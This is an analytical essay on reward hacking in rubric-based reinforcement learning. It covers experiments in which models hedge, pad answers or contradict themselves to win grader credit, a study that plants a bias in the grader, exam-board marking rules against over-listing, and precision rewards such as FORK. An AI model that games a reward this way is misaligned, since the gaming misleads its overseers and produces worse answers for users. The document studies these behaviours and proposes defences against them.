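Both figures combine all six strategies, so they don't show how often hedging succeeded. They also depend on the third model's verdicts. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, some from attacks and some ordinary. By majority vote, 19 were exploits and 23 were genuine. The model flagged 16 of the exploits and 6 of the genuine responses.

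The larger limitation is that the attacker had read the criterion and hedged because it was instructed to. The experiment shows that a capable model can often deceive a grader on purpose, but not that a policy will start hedging during training, when nobody suggests the strategy and the policy usually can't see the rubric.

### Planting a preference in the grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do observe behaviour that develops in training. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric grader:

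$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary score. A second grader sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main experiments). The researchers record the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy begins to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalls or falls.

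The four features are particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. None of them matches any of the four behaviours in the table at the start of this section. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on instruction following and on HealthBench, and the model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

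The timing of the exploits gives some indication of what would happen with hedging. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio for each feature, which is above 1 if the feature is more common among good answers and below 1 if it is less common. On HealthBench, blessing phrases had an odds ratio of 1.02, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.57, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460.

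Good medical answers often express caution, so a policy would probably find a grader's preference for caution early and a preference for contradictory answers late, if at all. This prediction rests on only six runs, but it is consistent with the exposure argument, which also predicts that hedging should appear before contradiction.

CHERRL could test the prediction by adding a bonus for arguing both sides. That experiment would measure how quickly a policy learns to argue both sides once doing so is rewarded. To find out whether ordinary rubric graders reward it, researchers would have to count how often it happens at several stages of a training run without the added bonus.

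### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Even if such a count showed an increase, the policy might not be hedging or contradicting itself because doing so earns credit.

Models may instead hedge because they imitate human text, and much professional writing is cautious. Training on human preferences may reinforce this. One method that Roy and colleagues compare extracts rules from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. Its 19 rules include disclosing uncertainties and recommending professional consultation in high-risk situations. But another method, applied to the same collection, produced a rule that favours the response that is "confident and direct in tone", so human preferences don't clearly favour hedging. If imitation explains the hedging, the base model should already hedge about as much as the trained policy.

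A model may also name two causes because it is uncertain which is right. Researchers could check this by asking each question many times. If uncertainty were the reason, the model would hedge mainly on questions where its answers vary. If training also increased hedging on questions the model answers consistently, the reward would be a more likely explanation.

Contradictions can also arise when a model fails to take earlier parts of a long answer into account. This could easily happen in the trained model's answer about a cough, which signed off and started again several times. Length also creates more opportunities for conflict. An answer with $n$ claims contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of claims, so going from 20 claims to 50 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 1,225. If every pair had the same small chance of conflict, contradictions would become more than six times as common, even if they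 earned no reward.

A fair test would therefore compare the trained policy's answers with equally long answers from the base model. It should also record where the contradictions occur. If they occur because they earn credit, they should cluster on points that rubrics often check, such as the main diagnosis or the dose, and on questions where the policy's best guess is often wrong. If the model is just failing to keep a long answer consistent, they should be about as common in asides that no criterion covers.

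## How do examiners stop candidates from writing everything they know?

A candidate in a written exam is in much the same position as the policy. The mark scheme, the examiners' rubric, stays secret until after the exam, and many questions give one mark for each correct point. A candidate who isn't sure which three reasons the examiner wants could write six. Exam boards' rules for marking the extra reasons differ a good deal.

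### When a wrong answer cancels a right one

AQA, an English exam board, uses what teachers call the list rule when a question asks for a set number of answers and a student gives more. Examiners using AQA's *A-level Biology Paper 3 Mark scheme* (2025) follow the principle "right + wrong = wrong". Each error cancels a correct answer, and a student with as many errors as there are marks gets zero. Neutral answers, which neither earn credit nor conflict with the right answer, don't affect the mark.

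The marked scripts below come from AQA's *GCSE Chemistry Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023), except the planets example, which comes from an earlier AQA chemistry mark scheme (2020).

| Question | Student's answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pH of an acidic solution? (1 mark) | green, 5 | 0 |
| | red, 5 | 1 |
| | red, 8 | 0 |
| Name two magnetic materials. (2 marks) | iron, steel, tin | 1 |
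| | cobalt, nickel, nail | 2 |
| Name two planets in the solar system. (2 marks) | Neptune, Mars, Moon | 1 |
| | Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon | 0 |

"Red" and "nail" are neutral. Universal indicator turns red in a strong acid, so "red" is consistent with a pH of 5 even though it isn't a pH. The indicator turns green in a solution of pH 7, so "green" contradicts the 5. The rule applies however students lay out their answer, because AQA's examiners mark it as a whole even when the paper provides numbered lines.

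When a question asks for one cause and only one can be right, the list rule gives zero to any response that asserts two. A candidate therefore scores higher on average by committing to the likelier cause.

It can also lower the mark of a student who knows everything the question asks for. In *Questions with Specific Instructions (AQA A Level Biology)*, a revision note for students, Brindle marks an answer to a question asking for three differences between DNA and tRNA. The student gives three correct differences, then wrongly adds that only DNA has hydrogen bonds. The answer gets two marks out of three, but would have earned all three without the last sentence.

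The rule's harshness depends on how it is read. Suppose a question asks for three answers and a student gives two right ones and one wrong one. None of these answers is extra, so the mark is 2. If the student adds a fourth answer that is also wrong, the two errors cancel both correct answers under a literal reading of AQA's wording, and the mark falls to 0. In Brindle's version, only errors among the extra answers cancel correct ones, so the mark would be 1.

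### Counting answers instead of errors

The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which examines doctors who want to become specialists, has a simpler rule for its short-answer questions. If a question asks for three answers and the candidate gives five, markers consider only the first three. They deduct nothing for wrong answers. Suppose the question asks for three causes of sudden chest pain and a candidate writes "heart attack, broken toe, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, pneumonia". Four of the five are reasonable, but the candidate gets only two marks. Extra answers earn nothing, so candidates do best to begin with the answers they are surest of.

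In an example from *Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)*, the Welsh exam board WJEC deducts one mark for each incorrect tick. "Rubric" here means an instruction printed on the exam paper. A student who should tick the three correct statements out of nine ticks four, including all three correct ones, and gets 3 − 1 = 2 marks. Ticking all nine would score zero, because 3 − 6 is negative and the mark can't go below zero.

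WJEC treats some written answers the same way. In one question, students have to give three prime numbers between 1 and 10. A student who writes "2, 3, 4, 5" has three right answers and one wrong one, and gets 2 marks. A student who writes "2, 3, 5, 7" has given all four primes, one more than required, and gets 3.

This deduction has a neat property. An extra answer that has a probability $p$ of being right adds $p$ marks on average and always costs one, so it changes the expected mark by

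$$p - 1$$

An extra answer never raises a student's expected mark, so even one the student is nearly certain of isn't worth giving. The exception is a student who already has the lowest possible mark, because a wrong answer can't reduce it.

Deducting a mark for each extra answer can give a different result from deducting one for each wrong answer. In an example from Cambridge International's mark scheme *Cambridge IGCSE* (2018), a candidate who should tick six statements ticks eight, of which five are right. Two ticks are extras, so the mark is 5 − 2 = 3. Three ticks are wrong, so the list rule, taken literally, would give 5 − 3 = 2.

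WJEC limits these deductions to questions with a short, fixed set of possible answers. Where many answers could be right, its examiners credit the correct ones up to the maximum mark and deduct nothing for extra answers.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some mark schemes specify case by case which mistakes count against a candidate. In Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, NOT labels an incorrect answer that cancels an otherwise correct one, and IGNORE labels an incorrect answer that the examiner can disregard. AQA makes the same distinction, using "reject" or "do not allow" for the first kind and "ignore" for the second.

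AQA's biology scheme shows how this works on a question about how bacteria divide. It gives one mark each for replication of the circular DNA, replication of the plasmids (small separate rings of DNA), and division of the cytoplasm. Two invented answers make the difference clear:

- "The circular DNA replicates by mitosis, the plasmids replicate and the cytoplasm divides." Bacteria don't carry out mitosis, and the scheme tells examiners to reject it for the first point. This answer gets 2.
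- "The circular DNA, plasmids and mitochondria replicate, and the cytoplasm divides." Bacteria don't have mitochondria either, but the scheme tells examiners to ignore statements about organelles. This answer gets 3.

The labels apply to particular marks, so an error cancels only the point it affects. They also work when the question doesn't ask for a fixed number of answers. For certain marks in physics calculations, Cambridge International has a general version that needs no list of expected mistakes. A learner who makes two contradictory points loses the mark, but wrong points that are irrelevant aren't penalised.

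### Deducting nothing

Wrong points lose no marks in the exams of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), according to tutors at OpenTuition, a site for accountancy students. In the thread *What if the answer contains sufficient correct points* (2023), a student described a six-mark question on audit procedures and an answer with eight points, two of them wrong or irrelevant. The tutor Kim Smith replied that markers read everything, relevant or not, and that ACCA has no negative marking. Ken Garrett, another tutor, wrote in the thread *negative marking* (2011) that ACCA had assured tutors of this, and that a wrong statement wastes only the time spent writing it.

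ACCA discourages lists mainly through what it gives marks for. *Read the mind of an SBR marker*, its guide to one of its financial reporting papers, warns candidates that they can't pass by listing everything they remember about an accounting standard. Many of the marks are for applying the standard to the company in the question. In the same guide, a marker gives credit for the right rule even though the candidate cited the wrong number for the standard. In Cambridge's terms, that error would be an IGNORE.

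Extra points still carry some risk. A tutor in another thread, *Marking*, says that candidates can lose some of the professional marks in ACCA's advanced audit paper for making trivial points when the question asked for "significant" or "principal" matters. Garrett (2017), in *Marking*, warns that wrong points may obscure the right ones, which is a human version of dilution.

### One answer under four rules

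Suppose a question asks for three planets and a student writes "Mars, the Moon, Venus, a gas giant, the Sun, Jupiter." Three of these are right and two are wrong. "A gas giant" describes a kind of planet without naming one, so assume the examiner treats it as neutral.

The last column of the table is about a different student, who has three answers, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. That student averages 2.40 marks. The column shows how this average changes if the student adds a fourth answer that is just as likely to be right.

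| Rule | Marking of the planets answer | Marks | Average with a fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deductions (ACCA) | 3 right | 3 | 2.79 |
| First answers only (Royal College) | Mars and Venus right, the Moon wrong | 2 | 2.40 |
| List rule, read literally (AQA) | 3 right − 2 wrong | 1 | 2.05 |
| Deduction for extras (WJEC) | 3 right − 3 extra | 0 | 2.20 |

The planets answer would get 1 mark under Cambridge's labels if the scheme listed both the Moon and the Sun as NOT, and 3 marks if it listed both as IGNORE. A student who wrote only "Mars, Venus, Jupiter" would get full marks under every rule.

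WJEC's deduction is harshest on the planets answer because it also counts the harmless "gas giant" as an extra. The list rule is harshest on the fourth answer because an extra answer increases the marks lost for any mistake among the first three. The fourth answer is worth writing only under the policy of no deductions, which the rubric rewards described earlier mostly follow.

An ACCA candidate still has a reason to leave things out, because the exam lasts a few hours and time spent on a doubtful point leaves less for other questions. The policy has no such constraint until its response approaches the length limit.

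### Penalties for guessing

Multiple-choice tests leave no room for extra text, but candidates can still collect marks for things they don't know by guessing. The traditional correction subtracts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. With $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong answers and $k$ options per question, the score is

$$S = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

A blind guess is right with probability $1/k$ and wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$. It therefore earns on average

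$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k-1}\times\frac{k-1}{k} = 0$$

The SAT, an American college entrance test, used this correction until 2016. Chance's *Musing About Changes in the SAT* gives the deduction as a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-option questions. Suppose a candidate knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40 blindly. About 8 guesses will be right and 32 wrong, so the score is 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number of answers the candidate knew.

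The correction doesn't make all guessing pointless, however. If the candidate's choice has a probability $p$ of being right, it earns on average

$$p - \frac{1-p}{k-1} = \frac{pk-1}{k-1}$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is greater than $1/k$. Someone who can rule out two of five options has a one in three chance with the rest and gains a sixth of a mark per guess. On 12 such questions, a candidate who guesses scores two marks more on average than an equally knowledgeable candidate who leaves them blank. The second candidate loses marks for caution, or for not having worked out the odds.

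There is some evidence that boys guess more than girls on multiple-choice tests and omit fewer questions. *The Long-Term Effects of Teachers' Gender Stereotypes* (2022) cites a 1991 study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai, which suggested that this partly explains why boys do better on these tests. The 2022 paper mentions this only as one plausible explanation, so it doesn't show how much a penalty for wrong answers adds to the gap.

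Presentation seems to matter too. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) notes that test takers seem to prefer a reward for leaving a question blank to a penalty for getting it wrong. The two can be equivalent. On a test with $n$ questions, $O$ of them left blank, giving $1/k$ of a mark for each blank produces the score

$$R + \frac{O}{k} = \frac{n}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,S$$

This is just the corrected score $S$ on a different scale, so every candidate keeps the same rank.

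The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the penalty for wrong answers. Its announcement (College Board, 2014) cites simplicity and transparency and doesn't mention cautious candidates. It does encourage students to choose the best answer to every question, so they no longer have to decide whether to guess, a decision on which they had differed. EdSurge's *Do New SAT Scoring Rules Reward Guessing* (2014) reports the journalist Walt Hickey's objection that more guessing adds statistical noise to the scores. Guessing does add noise compared with leaving blanks, but if candidates guess anyway, the penalty adds more. For 20 blind guesses with five options each, the standard deviation is about 1.8 marks without the penalty and 2.2 with it.

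A larger penalty can make ticking everything a very bad idea. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough* (2023) describes the scoring of the JEE, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Where several options may be correct, a candidate who selects all the correct ones gets 4 marks. An incomplete selection without errors gets 1 mark per correct option, and a selection with any wrong option gets −2. Suppose a candidate is sure that A and B are right and D is wrong, and thinks C is right with probability $p$. Adding C gives 4 marks if it is right and −2 if it isn't. Leaving C out gives 2 marks if it was right and 4 if it wasn't. Adding it pays only if

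$$4p - 2(1-p) > 2p + 4(1-p)$$

or $p$ above 75%. A doubtful addition here puts the credit for the certain answers at risk, which almost never happens when a reward adds up criteria one by one.

The paper also tested whether GPT-4 could use the marking rules to decide when to skip a question. Without the rules in its prompt, it gained 489 marks and lost 181, for a total of 308. With the rules and the option to skip, it gained 404 and lost 206, for a total of 198. It skipped questions it would have got right, but didn't avoid its mistakes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses a similar prompt based on the classical correction. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, and training under a penalty is different from reading about one, because in training the policy doesn't need to work out the odds itself.

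### More valid points than marks

Exam boards also limit what a long answer can earn by setting the maximum mark below the number of valid points. One question in AQA's biology paper is whether candidates would support using two drugs for asbestosis, a lung disease, on the basis of a trial in another disease. The mark scheme lists eight valid reasons, four on each side, but the question is worth four marks, with at most three for either side. Four objections earn 3 marks, three objections and one supporting reason earn 4, and all eight reasons also earn 4. Stating a position without a reason earns nothing. This scheme lets examiners reward candidates for considering both sides without giving extra marks for an exhaustive list.

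Examiners agree less often on a mark when the scheme allows more valid points than the question has marks. Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared the marks of assistant examiners with those of the team leaders who checked their work, using more than 114,000 pairs of marks from 38 exam papers set by Cambridge Assessment's boards. On questions worth one or two marks, exact agreement was about 4 percentage points lower under these schemes. The gap was larger on questions worth more.

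Bramley uses a question that asks for two types of rock to illustrate why extra valid points might lead examiners to disagree. The examiner has to compare each answer with three possibilities (igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic). Changing the question to "two types of rock other than igneous" would leave two, but it would be unfair to a pupil who knows only igneous and one other. Higher agreement is of little use if the changed question measures the wrong thing. The study compared existing questions and didn't vary the mark schemes experimentally, so it can't show that the extra valid points caused the disagreement.

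Bramley found that examiners agreed less often on questions worth more marks, roughly as if each mark were a separate chance to disagree. For short written answers, they agreed on 96.7% of one-mark questions. If the same rate applied to each point in a 30-point scheme, two examiners would reach the same total only about 37% of the time. Many RubricHub rubrics are that long, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the questions Bramley studied. Random disagreements like these matter less for training than a grader's consistent bias towards giving credit.

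For longer answers, examiners often compare the whole answer with descriptions of several levels and choose the best fit, rather than counting points. In one question from AQA's chemistry scheme, students compare copper with another metal for making pans. Relevant points that aren't logically linked earn at most 2 of the 4 marks. "Copper conducts better, is denser and costs more" therefore can't earn more than 2, however many properties the student adds. "Copper conducts better, so it heats food more quickly, but it costs more, so the pan is more expensive" can earn 3 or 4. Examiners ignore irrelevant points, but they can't give full marks if an incorrect statement contradicts a correct one.

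Among Bramley's questions worth 10 marks or more, examiners agreed more often when they used levels than when they used a points scheme. The comparison is weak, because only seven of those questions used a points scheme and the questions with levels came mostly from particular subjects. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a long checklist gives more reliable grades than one overall judgement, and it fits with the good results of the whole-checklist rating described earlier.

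### Rules that an automatic grader could use

The list rule, the first-answers rule and the deduction for extras all require the examiner and the candidate to know how many answers are wanted. A message like "My baby has a fever" doesn't specify a number. A rubric's author could set one for particular decisions, because a patient can only receive one starting dose and a parent needs one clear instruction about when to call a doctor. For those decisions, "right + wrong = wrong" would work much as it does in AQA's pH question. In the rest of the answer, nobody can tell which statements are extras, and WJEC's examiners make no deductions on questions as open as this.

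Cambridge's labels suit rubrics better because they work without a number. In the bicarbonate example, the criterion for recommending about 150 mEq could add "NOT if the response also recommends giving the full 780 mEq". A response that recommended both would then lose the 5 points for the correct dose, whereas the original rubric deducts at most 1. An IGNORE label could keep a response from losing credit for a harmless slip.

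It is hard to know which errors to list. AQA's examiners read a sample of real scripts before marking begins and agree on how to treat answers that the scheme didn't anticipate. Rubric authors could do the same with samples from the policy, though they would have to repeat it as training changed the answers. Listing errors may not make grading more consistent, either. Bramley found that, on the most tightly defined questions, examiners agreed less when the scheme named a wrong answer, perhaps because they matched the student's words to the scheme without noticing that the answer was marked as wrong. A general rule that contradictions cancel credit removes the need for a list, but it works only if the grader can find the contradictions.

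Caps are the exam method that transfers most easily to rubric rewards. If a rubric lists eight reasonable causes of a symptom and gives full credit for any three, a response that names three earns all the points. Naming all eight earns the same score, so the cap removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalize it. A cap could also limit the total credit for safety disclaimers.

The correction for guessing doesn't apply directly to open questions, because they have no fixed number of options. A penalty that sets a confidence threshold could replace it. If a correct claim earns one point and a wrong one loses $c$, making a claim raises the expected score only when its probability of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. A 3-point penalty therefore requires more than 75% confidence. This works for claims the grader can check, but it doesn't discourage claims that are true but useless. In an exam,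 the time limit restricts those, and a rubric reward needs some substitute, such as a length penalty or a measure of precision.

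## What changes when the reward also measures precision?

A plain length penalty lowers the reward equally for useful and useless sentences of the same length. Measuring precision instead means judging each part of an answer and counting how much of it belongs there. People who evaluate question-answering systems have tried to do this for more than twenty years, and the gaps in their measures matter more when those measures are used to train a policy.

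### Nuggets and a character allowance

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested a way to score answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" As Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, an assessor lists "information nuggets", facts that a response either contains or doesn't, and marks the essential ones as vital. Recall is the share of vital nuggets that the response contains.

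Recall alone would have rewarded systems for returning everything. But true precision would require a count of everything the response says, and NIST's assessors found this unworkable. (How many facts are there in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'"?) They used length as a rough substitute. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, vital or not. Precision is 1 within the allowance. For a longer response with $m$ nuggets and $L$ characters, the formula simplifies to

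$$P = \frac{100\,m}{L}$$

The final score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in an F-measure:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the $F_\beta$ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually called F1, which is low if either is low. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more influence.

The pilot set $\beta$ to 5, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary. In the Reeve example, the response contains two of three vital nuggets and one that isn't vital, so its recall is 0.67 and its allowance is 300 characters. If the response stays within the allowance, it scores 0.68. If the same three nuggets came in 3,000 characters, precision would fall to 0.1 but the score only to 0.55. With $\beta = 1$, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.17. The choice of $\beta$ also changed which system came first in the pilot, from one that averaged 936 characters when recall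 counted most to one that averaged 165 when precision counted more.

NIST then used the method in its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives a $\beta$ of 3. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) revived nugget evaluation for language models that search documents before they answer.

Under the character allowance, the penalty for extra text depends only on its length, so a false sentence is penalized as much as a true one of equal length. A nugget stated in 20 characters also leaves room for 80 characters of padding.

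### Counting supported facts

Language models made it practical to check the text itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a response $y$ into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and check each against a source such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

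Human annotators applied this to biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and accuracy was lower in the later parts of a biography. If that pattern holds more widely, the last material added to a long answer will tend to be the least reliable.

FActScore does not measure recall. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or by declining to answer, since the average includes only the questions it answers. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time. The score also weights every fact equally, so a birthplace counts as much as the achievement that made the person famous.

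Wei and colleagues added a form of recall in 2024 with LongFact, a test of long factual answers. They count the supported facts, $S$, and compare them with a fixed target, $K$:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

According to *HalluLens* (2025), the targets are based on the lengths that people prefer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 facts and 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with the target of 64, which by the formula corresponds to about 39 supported facts per answer.

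The target doesn't depend on the question. A parent who asks what to do about a fever may need three facts, but an answer with only three would score below 0.1 at $K = 64$. Any supported fact counts towards the target, whether or not the reader needs it. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a target of 100 and, like the original test, adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt. That is reasonable for testing what a model knows, but as a training reward it would encourage the model to list facts until it reached the target.

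### From criteria to sentences

Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK, which uses the rubric to determine what the reader needs. The calculation has five steps.

A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and phrases such as "in summary". The grader then identifies which units help satisfy each criterion.

Next, the units that help satisfy a criterion share one point of credit equally. If $K_j$ units help satisfy criterion $j$, each gets $1/K_j$ from it, and a unit's total credit $c_i$ is the sum over all the criteria it helps satisfy. If only one sentence in the response gives the correct dose, it gets the full point, but if four sentences give it, each gets a quarter of a point.

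The grader then sets a threshold $\tau$ for the response, and a unit counts as necessary if $c_i \geq \tau$. The grader receives the question, the units and their credits, but not the rubric. Its instructions recommend a low threshold for questions that call for a list, where several sentences may properly share a criterion, and a higher one for questions with a short answer. The grader must also remove units that repeat an earlier one.

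Finally, the grader checks whether each unit is factually correct. A sentence with several claims fails if any one of them is wrong. Precision is then

$$P = \frac{\text{number of units that are both necessary and correct}}{\text{number of units}}$$

and the reward is the F-measure that NIST used, with ordinary rubric coverage as the recall term.

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria. A ten-sentence response satisfies four of them, and eight of its sentences are both necessary and correct. Adding 20 sentences would satisfy the fifth criterion, but only nine of the 30 sentences would then be necessary and correct.

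| | Ten sentences | Thirty sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Precision | 8/10 = 0.80 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| FORK reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| FORK reward, $\beta = 1.25$ | 0.80 | 0.52 |

A reward for coverage alone gives the long version a higher score. Under FORK with $\beta = 1$, satisfying the fifth criterion raises the reward only if it takes at most three extra sentences, one of which is good. A fourth extra sentence would lower the reward to 0.78, which is less than it was before any were added.

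The policy still has to guess what the rubric contains, but a wrong guess now lowers the reward. Adding one sentence to the ten raises the reward to 0.90 if the sentence satisfies the fifth criterion and lowers it to 0.76 if it doesn't. The sentence is therefore worth adding only if its chance of success is above about 28%, whereas under the ordinary sum any chance above zero was enough.

### Two causes, one false sentence

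A precision term does less to deter contradictions. In the earlier choice between cause A, at 60% confidence, and cause B, at 40%, suppose one of the ten sentences states the cause. If the policy asserts A and is right, the reward is 0.80, as before. If it is wrong, the response satisfies one fewer criterion and has one fewer good sentence, so the reward is 0.65. Committing to A earns 0.74 on average.

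A response that asserts A in one sentence and B in another always satisfies the criterion, as long as the grader only looks for the true cause. It has eleven sentences, eight of them good, and scores 0.76. Asserting both still scores higher than committing to one answer, but only by 0.02, compared with 0.08 when coverage is the whole reward. The gain disappears only when the policy is more than about 75% sure of its best guess.

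FORK counts the false cause as one bad sentence among eleven, so it would matter even less in a longer answer. The list rule in English science exams is much harsher because a wrong answer cancels a right one.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a model trained on coverage alone contradicts itself. The problem is to find the work that a force field does on a particle moving around a circle. The model correctly calculates $2\pi$. It then adds a verification step, in which it claims that the field is conservative and that the work around a closed path is therefore zero. It still keeps $2\pi$ as its answer and concludes that the field is not conservative. The model trained with FORK stops after the correct calculation.

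In this single example, the response gives $2\pi$ as its result throughout, so it doesn't seem to be hedging between two answers. This kind of contradiction probably comes from writing more than the problem needs. FORK could discourage it just by ensuring that the extra step doesn't increase the reward.

### What FORK changed in training

Ryu and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with several rewards, using the same grader each time, then measured the results with GPT-5.4. The table shows the medical runs. "Wins" is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

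| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Wins | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
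| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

With $\beta = 1$, FORK kept about three quarters of the coverage gained with the standard reward, and its precision was higher than the untrained model's. With $\beta = 1.25$, coverage was 35.8, about the same as with the standard reward, and precision was 49.0. The answers at this setting were less than half as long as those with the standard reward, so most of the extra text produced under the standard reward had added no coverage.

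The abstract understates FORK's improvement over "the original recall-based reward". It reports that win rates rise from 10.6% to 68.0% and, on HealthBench, from 22.1% to 74.1%. But 10.6% and 22.1% are the win rates for OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues that adds new criteria at every training step. The win rates for the original reward are 3.1% and 7.1%.

GPT-5.4's detailed ratings ease the earlier concern that its instructions favour short answers. FORK's answers are longer than the untrained model's and rated lower for conciseness (4.49 against 5.58 on a scale of 1 to 7). They won because they rated higher for completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety (6.06 against 5.46), although they rated slightly lower for correctness and relevance. FORK also rated higher for completeness than the standard reward despite its lower coverage, perhaps because a judge that reads the whole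 answer gives less credit for points that are hard to find.

The win rates still depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK measured precision with criteria that a model wrote before training by comparing the untrained model's answers with those of a model trained on coverage. This variant won 20.7% of medical comparisons under the main instructions and 88.6% under instructions taken from OnlineRubrics. FORK with $\beta = 1$ won 68.0% and 84.8%. It beat the untrained model under both sets of instructions, but which precision measure is best depends on the set used.

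In science the effects were smaller, and coverage suffered more on one of the tests. These runs used $\beta = 1.25$.

| | Standard coverage | FORK |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, RubricHub science | 31.4 | 30.4 |
| Precision | 33.5 | 45.1 |
| Characters | 4,453 | 3,038 |
| Wins | 38.6% | 61.5% |
| Coverage, ResearchQA | 64.4 | 58.9 |
| Wins, ResearchQA | 16.1% | 67.1% |

Standard training raised coverage on ResearchQA above the untrained model's 48.3. FORK's gain was about a third smaller, but the judge preferred its answers by a wide margin.

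### Why extra criteria against padding failed

Ryu and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, leaving the reward alone and adding two criteria to every rubric to forbid the unwanted behaviour. One requires every part of the response to be needed, with nothing repeated or padded, and the other requires every claim to be correct. The resulting model won only 4.3% of medical comparisons, barely more than the model trained with the standard reward.

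Both criteria are all-or-nothing. A response fails the first if it contains one superfluous sentence, and adding fifty more adds no further penalty. A long medical answer from a small model will nearly always contain something unneeded and something wrong. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail both criteria, the criteria don't affect how the responses compare with each other, so the policy learns nothing from these criteria on that prompt.

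An ablation tests this explanation fairly directly. The grader answers almost the same two questions, whether the content is correct and whether the answer needs it, but for each sentence separately. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both, and the reward is again the F-measure. This version won 44.0% of comparisons, and its answers were half as long, at 4,312 characters. Each bad sentence now reduced the reward, and coverage could no longer make up for very low precision. The ablation doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

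Heavier weights for absence-based criteria failed for a similar reason. The grader raised the weight of each such criterion until violating it took away at least as many points as the answer could gain from the presence-based criteria it guards. Precision was still slightly lower than with the standard reward. Each criterion penalizes an answer only once, whatever its weight, and most absence-based criteria concern a particular mistake. A criterion against recommending a certain drug, for example, doesn't penalize three irrelevant paragraphs on air filters.

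OnlineRubrics did better and reached the highest coverage on RubricHub's medical questions, but its answers were still almost as long as those produced under the standard reward. New criteria can describe faults that appear during training, but each one is added to the same sum.

A general criterion can sometimes help. The one added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered some appropriateness. Such a criterion probably works only if it has a large weight, as that one did, and some responses in each group pass it.

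### One overall preference

In the "overall preference" run, the grader compared each response with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. The reward was 1 if the grader preferred the new response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

This method's win rates of 65.4% and 71.6% were almost as high as FORK's, and its answers were about the same length. The 2.6-point gap on the 1,391 medical test questions could easily be due to chance. However, the method trains the policy to beat the untrained model, which is also what the test measures, so it started with an advantage.

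The preference reward raised coverage of the rubric weight from the untrained model's 22.6% to only 27.5%, compared with 32.5% for FORK. A likely reason is that the reward stops rising once a response is clearly better than the untrained model's. If all 16 responses beat the untrained model's, the policy gets no signal to include one more important fact. With a stronger opponent, the reward would keep distinguishing good responses from better ones for longer.

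### Necessary according to whom?

In FORK, the rubric alone determines whether a sentence is necessary. A sentence that serves no criterion gets zero credit and, under the instructions, is never necessary. If the rubric for the baby with a fever had no criterion for asking the baby's age, a response that included the question would lose precision. Under the standard reward, the same question would not lower the score.

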